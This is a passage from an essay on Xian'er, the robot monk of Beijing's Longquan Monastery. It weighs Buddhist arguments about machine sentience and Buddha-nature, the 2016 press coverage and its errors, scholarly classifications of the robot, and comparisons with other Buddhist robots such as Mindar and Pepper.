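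Zhu adds that machines lack a body with senses. A Buddhist can't treat this as decisive, because traditional Buddhist cosmology includes a formless realm whose inhabitants are sentient without physical bodies. One of two weaker arguments appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Zhu concludes that a logical machine cannot match a human mind. That would follow only if people did not have such limits, and Zhu admits that people cannot compute many of the problems that machines cannot compute.

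The other argument is that machines only follow programs that someone wrote in advance, so they never make mistakes and cannot be creative. Apart from the claim about mistakes, this fairly describes a robot with stock replies, but not systems that learn from examples, whose makers often cannot predict what they will produce.

### Buddha-nature in robots and stones

Mori reaches a much friendlier conclusion about robots, but his argument does not rely on their being conscious. Tricycle calls his 1974 book *The Buddha in the Robot* a classic in robotics and AI. Shigeki Moro traces Mori's argument in *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-Nature, Ethics", 2020). Mori starts from the saying that all sentient beings have Buddha-nature and extends "sentient beings" to plants and even stones, and therefore to robots. Moro finds a similar reading in Nikkyō Niwano, the founder of a modern Japanese lay Buddhist movement,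 whom Mori often cites. Mori also says that robots have no afflictions such as greed. His Zen teacher told him that they are therefore already awakened, and that only humans are deluded.

Moro, who teaches at Hanazono University in Japan, objects that this gives no reason to treat a robot differently from a stone. He also thinks Mori's ethics is really about people. Mori wants them to respect robots as part of their own training, which doesn't make the robot something a person could wrong. Both objections seem right.

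Moro's test for sentience is consciousness. He thinks a computer might acquire a stream of consciousness, and that harming it would then be wrong for the same reason that harming an animal is. He doesn't claim that any machine has one. His position is compatible with what the Longquan monks told Travagnin, with or without the "(yet)".

Chinese Buddhists argued over similar questions long before there were robots. Koga (2015), in *中国仏教の仏性論* ("The Theory of Buddha-Nature in Chinese Buddhism"), describes how the eighth-century Chan monk Shenhui denied that bamboo and yellow flowers have Buddha-nature, and asked in which scripture the Buddha had predicted that they would awaken. Shenhui could cite the Nirvana Sutra, which excludes walls, tiles and stones. Zhanran, of the Tiantai school, answered that Buddha-nature is another name for the true reality of things, which is present everywhere. Huiyuan,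 a sixth-century scholar, had already drawn a distinction that makes these positions easier to reconcile. He separated the capacity to know, which only sentient beings have, from the reality that a Buddha knows, which is in everything. A stone or a robot can have the second kind of Buddha-nature without the first.

A more recent Buddhistdoor essay, *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?*, also treats Buddha-nature and sentience as separate questions. It argues that insentient things can have Buddha-nature and even become Buddhas, but says that nobody yet knows whether sentient AI is possible.

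Travagnin is less careful about this. She borrows a list of six ways to regard humanoid robots from the researchers Min-sun Kim and Eun-joo Kim, one of which is as a "sentient other". She suggests that Xian'er could be a "sentient/living other" for Buddhists who see Buddha-nature in everything, but she doesn't name any who saw the robot that way. If they followed Huiyuan, they would have no reason to. In her conclusion she puts Xian'er under "human substitutes" instead.

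### Realms of rebirth and ordination

If a robot were sentient, Buddhists would have to place it in one of the six realms. In *Could AI-Humanoid Robots be Included within the Six Paths of Cyclic Existence*, Tsai (2025) considers placing robots among the asuras, who are neither human nor divine and fight constantly with the gods. Tsai compares AI to the asuras because of its unusual powers and the rivalry among the companies that make it.

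Buddhist texts recognise four kinds of birth, from an egg, from a womb, from moisture and by transformation, in which a being just appears. Tsai provisionally places AI in the last category. Otherwise, AI would fall outside the six realms and belong to the insentient world, like a rock. Tsai declines to add a seventh realm, sets aside whether stones have Buddha-nature, and leaves open whether AI is sentient.

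Tsai's classification is an ingenious way to sort sentient machines, but it gives little help in deciding whether any exist. Quarrelsome behaviour doesn't make something an asura unless it is already sentient, and having no parents doesn't prove birth by transformation, since inanimate objects such as chairs have no parents either. Much of Tsai's evidence comes from chatbots Tsai had prompted to discuss AI as an asura, and Tsai admits that the comparison is a one-sided metaphor.

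Travagnin asks whether a robot could serve as a fully ordained monk, and cites Mori's view as a reason to see no difference between humans and robots. But that reasoning would also qualify a stone for ordination. Even a sentient robot would have trouble meeting the traditional requirement that candidates be human, and a robot without consciousness could not intend to keep the precepts. None of the accounts of Xian'er's unveiling mentions an ordination, and the monks who said that robots lack consciousness had no apparent reason to think Xian'er was an ordained monk.

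## How visitors, journalists and scholars judged it

The reporters who made Xian'er famous in the spring of 2016 wanted to know what it would say and did not ask whether it was conscious or ordained. Few got much of an answer from the robot itself. Their stories reused the same few quotations, and scholars later cited some of them as evidence of what visitors thought.

### The coverage of spring 2016

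The English-language coverage grew out of Chinese reports. On 7 April, Chen called Xian'er "an internet celebrity" on China Daily's website, taking the details from that day's Beijing News and the photographs from Xinhua. The South China Morning Post's early story also relied on Xinhua. The description was premature, since Cheng reported two days later that the robot's WeChat account had just over 5,000 followers. Xianfan hoped for 100,000. The account passed a million the following year, so the publicity may have made the robot famous.

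The best-known reports differ a good deal in how close their writers got to the robot:

| Outlet | Date in 2016 | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 21 April | A visit to the monastery |
| The Guardian | 26 April | Quotations from Reuters and the state broadcaster CCTV |
| The New York Times | 27 April | A visit without access to the robot, the WeChat account and Chinese news reports |
| CNN | 30 May | A visit and a conversation with the robot |

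Other outlets, including the Taipei Times (2016), ran Reuters' text. Smithsonian Magazine based its story on Reuters, the Guardian and The New York Times.

News outlets introduced small errors as they repeated the story. Reuters wrote that the robot answered questions about Buddhism and daily life, which the Guardian changed to daily life "at the 500-year-old temple". CNN said the temple was 1,700 years old, but it was a little over 1,050 if the founding date of 957 is right. MCLC's *Turn to Buddhism*, a press article that circulated on an academic mailing list that September, says the monks introduced the robot "this past spring", which is about half a year too late. These errors are minor, but the many stories about Xian'er should not be counted as independent observations.

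The New York Times misleadingly called Xian'er "the world's first robot monk" in its opening sentence. The monastery had claimed only a Chinese first on its poster in Guangzhou. Baffelli (2021), in *The Android and the Fax*, a study of robots in Japanese Buddhism, notes that a funeral chapel in Yokohama had used a robot priest since 1993, which could deliver prayers for seven Buddhist sects, Shinto and two Christian denominations. Someone could defend the newspaper's phrase by arguing that a monk has to live in a monastery or hold a conversation, but the newspaper did not make that argument. The phrase also leads readers to compare Xian'er with a human monk, when a talking toy would be a closer match.

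Longquan counted thirteen social media articles a day between April 2016 and January 2017, or about 4,000 in total, with fewer than 200 responding users each. Many were probably reposts.

### Testing the answers

Staff would not let a New York Times reporter talk to the robot, so the newspaper put its questions to the WeChat account. Told "I'm not happy", the account replied, "If you're not happy, what can anyone else do about it?" The newspaper called Xian'er "no sentimentalist" and presented this reply as comedy, along with the promise to ask "my master" about another Cultural Revolution and the rebuke to someone who wants to die.

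The reply about unhappiness draws on a recognisable Buddhist idea, that people make their own troubles, which is also the title of the first comic book. The reply to "I want to die" has the same scolding tone, which could do real harm there. A human counsellor would try to find out whether the person was in danger, and would stay with them or get help. The chatbot could do none of this, so its writers had to write for the worst case.

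One line telling the person to call a hotline or talk to someone nearby would have been much safer and would not have required better software, so the failure was partly editorial. The New York Times did not ask the monastery about the reply, or at least did not report an answer, and it is unclear whether anyone changed it.

The monastery also encouraged people to bring their troubles to Xian'er. The communication scholar Pauline Hope Cheong visited in June 2018 for *Religion, Robots and Rectitude* (2020) and saw large posters in the animation centre advertising "24 hours interaction" with an online version that could provide "counseling on your troubles". A Beijing News reporter had already asked the robot what to do about his wife's bad temper. It told him to hang on, adding, "I can't advise you to divorce." The reply is conventional advice and a decent joke, but only if the problem is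 no more serious than a bad temper.

When CNN's reporters met Xian'er, it at first kept spinning its head and rebuffing them, which they treated as a child's mood. A fault is at least as likely, because Cheong's team had to repeat and rephrase its questions several times. When they asked what Xian'er least liked to do, the software interpreted this as a question about what it liked to eat. Staff eventually brought out a wireless microphone. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, *(Re)membering Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cheong adds that a temple worker suggested synonyms and simpler wording until the robot responded. The software may also have misinterpreted CNN's reporters, or one of the robot's touch sensors may have set off a stock complaint. Journalists who wrote about a moody little monk were describing a character its makers had written, and that character made the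 robot's faults seem charming.

### What visitors thought

Visitors quoted by reporters liked the robot's looks more than they trusted its advice. Michelle Yu, a tourist and practising Buddhist, told Reuters that Xian'er was "really cute and adorable" and would make people want to understand Buddhism. Liu Jiyue, a non-Buddhist student, told CNN that it was like a temple mascot and made Buddhism "much more accessible".

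Many of the visitors who spoke to The New York Times doubted that Xian'er could help people with their problems. Zhang Ping, who had heard of the robot but not seen it, said it relied on "permutations and combinations of words" and might not be able to deal with deep personal issues. She thought a machine could probably do so within twenty years. Wang Yiren, a 23-year-old Buddhist who volunteered at the temple, said no robot would ever be advanced enough to understand human feelings, and that this one did not live up to her expectations. He Haikun, 33, thought talking to a robot might help someone who had nobody else.

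Zhang described the software well for someone who had never used it. Her forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since within ten years people were discussing their personal troubles at length with chatbots built on large language models. That doesn't settle her disagreement with Wang, who was talking about whether a machine could understand feelings, because a program might give useful advice without understanding them. He Haikun's point is the most practical of the three, but it assumes that the robot would do no harm, which the reply to "I want to die" makes doubtful.

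Reporters chose these five people, but Cheong uses two of them, Yu and Liu, as evidence that the robot attracts visitors. She credits Yu's remark to the Washington Post, although Reuters had published it six days earlier. She herself interviewed ten priests and volunteers, and she recommends that later researchers interview visitors, whom nobody seems to have surveyed.

Cheong cites another researcher, Ke, who wrote in 2016 that children and young people filled the animation centre at weekends and asked for Xian'er as soon as they came in. Ke was touched to see a toddler put his hands together in prayer before the robot. This may not be an exception to Travagnin's report that nobody bowed to it, because Buddhists also join their palms to greet each other, and the toddler could easily have been copying the adults.

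Even the temple's volunteers disagreed about the robot. One told Cheong that it was "not that impressive yet". Another, who worked in publicity, had watched a visitor with a background in AI enjoy talking with it and wondered whether her department would one day be unnecessary.

### Travagnin's classifications

Travagnin's 2020 article is the most thorough attempt to say what kind of thing Xian'er was. Her interviews and visits at Longquan are good evidence of what the makers intended. Her evidence about the public is weaker because it comes mainly from comments under the WeChat account's posts. People who comment on a cartoon monk's account are mostly his fans, and she doesn't say how many comments she read.

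She first describes Xian'er as "edutainment", media designed to both entertain and educate. This is the least controversial of her labels, and it fits the monks' account. It is easy to confirm that Xian'er entertains people, but nobody has measured what they learn from it.

Second, Travagnin describes Xian'er as a brand that includes comics, souvenirs, animations, a robot, a WeChat account and a restaurant. The monks told her that Xian'er was better known outside China than the abbot, Xuecheng. The comics don't print Xuecheng's name, which she thinks may have kept fans from linking the two. Cheong found the character's picture even on the wooden signs to the library and the cafeteria. This is the best supported of Travagnin's descriptions, and it explains how Xian'er could be so famous when hardly anyone had met the robot.

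She then calls Xian'er a "human substitute", because it mirrors a human monk and talks to believers online as a monk might. This is harder to accept, since the same monks told her that robots could not replace humans, and Xian'er took over very few of a monk's duties. "Substitute" is reasonable if it means only that people chat with Xian'er when no monk is available.

Travagnin draws on the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's idea of the "posthuman", in which humans are no longer at the centre but have not disappeared. Travagnin applies it to Xian'er because the robot copies a cartoon, the cartoon copies a beginner monk, and neither the robot nor the cartoon would mean anything without the human sangha. She is right that they depend on people, but a glove puppet of a monk would depend on people in the same way, so it is unclear what "posthuman" adds.

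Travagnin is more sceptical of "misembodiment", Geraci's term for a move towards a body "purified" of its humanness. She thinks it suits In-myung, a fictional robot in a 2012 Korean film that lives in a monastery and reaches enlightenment. It suits Xian'er less well because Longquan advertised the robot's human weaknesses: it is naughty and lazy, loves ice cream and talks like a small boy. She concedes that the term fits better in the comics where the boy and the robot meet, because the robot is the less human of the two. Her doubt still seems justified, since people are supposed to like Xian'er for the human faults that Geraci's robots have lost.

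### Later scholars

Cheong disagrees that the robot is a substitute, although she wasn't replying to Travagnin. In *Bounded Religious Automation at Work* (2021), she argues that the clergy decide what a religious robot does and can use it to strengthen their own authority. A lead monk described Xian'er to her as a "temple assistant". At Longquan, staff controlled who saw the robot, its answers came largely from the abbot, and when it couldn't answer, it referred people to "my master".

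The first two points are convincing. The third depends on people knowing who the master was. The fans Travagnin describes apparently didn't connect Xian'er with Xuecheng, and to them "my master" would have meant the old monk in the cartoon. This could also help explain why the character outlived the abbot's disgrace, which came about eight weeks after Cheong's visit.

Cheong also recorded the clearest statement by anyone at Longquan about what the robot could not do. A senior priest told her that robots have no inner spiritual experiences, compassion or self-consciousness, so Xian'er "cannot spiritually guide others" towards enlightenment. The priest added that it has no soul and so cannot provide "soul care". "Soul" is a strange word for a Buddhist to use, and it may come from the translation. The remark supports what the monks told Travagnin, a different researcher, but it is hard to reconcile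 with the posters offering counselling.

In the 2023 preprint *Dis- and Re-Embodiment in Religious Practices*, Stano applies "misembodiment" much more widely than Travagnin does. Stano discusses Xian'er alongside a robot arm that waves a lamp before a Hindu god and a German machine that gives blessings, and calls all three "officiants". Stano argues that these machines have bodies but do not experience the world through them, so they can't make sense of a ritual or of the people taking part. This is a reasonable objection to a robot priest, but it has little to do with Xian'er, which did not officiate at anything. Stano relies on Travagnin and press reports for the facts about Xian'er.

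*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* makes a less well-supported claim, that Xian'er is an example of how the Buddhist idea that everything can become a Buddha appears in popular culture. Some Buddhists do hold that view, but nobody at Longquan is on record giving it as a reason for building the robot.

### Mindar, Pepper and Buddharoid

Other Buddhist robots have come with much bigger claims. Mindar, an android that a Kyoto temple unveiled in 2019, is 195 centimetres tall, cost about 25 million yen and opens its sermon by announcing that it is Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. According to Baffelli, the temple holds that Kannon "has transformed into a robot", which explains why priests would prostrate themselves before it.

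Yet the same sermon includes the line "A robot is not a sentient being that suffers distress." Mindar tells its audience that it is free of attachments but can never have a sympathetic heart, which only humans have. So even a temple that presented a machine as a bodhisattva did not present it as conscious. The sermon is a recording, and the people who question Mindar are projections on the wall. About ten people were there when Baffelli attended in January 2020. She reports that some visitors cry and others think it inappropriate for a robot to preach.

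Pepper had a lower status but a more serious job, chanting scriptures and tapping a drum at funerals. Stano gives the price as about 50,000 yen, compared with more than 240,000 for a human priest. Travagnin writes that Pepper has been officiating at funerals for years, while Baffelli says only that it drew media attention when it appeared at one. Neither says how many funerals it has performed at. Unlike Xian'er, Pepper was offered as a cheaper replacement for a priest.

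Longquan gave Xian'er a robe and a monk's name but did not ordain it. NUS mentions a newer robot, Gabi, reportedly the first robot that South Korean Buddhists have formally ordained as a monk. The Next Web's *A $13,500 Unitree robot was ‘ordained’ at Seoul’s Jogyesa Temple* puts "ordained" in quotation marks, but argues that including a robot in a ritual is less of a mistake in a tradition that draws no sharp line between sentient and insentient things.

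Buddharoid, which Kyoto University presented in February 2026, uses a language model to deliver Buddhist teachings, so it can respond to what a particular person has said. Xian'er's stock replies could not do that, but the monks at Longquan could have read them all in advance and removed the bad ones, which is impossible when a machine composes its answers as it goes.
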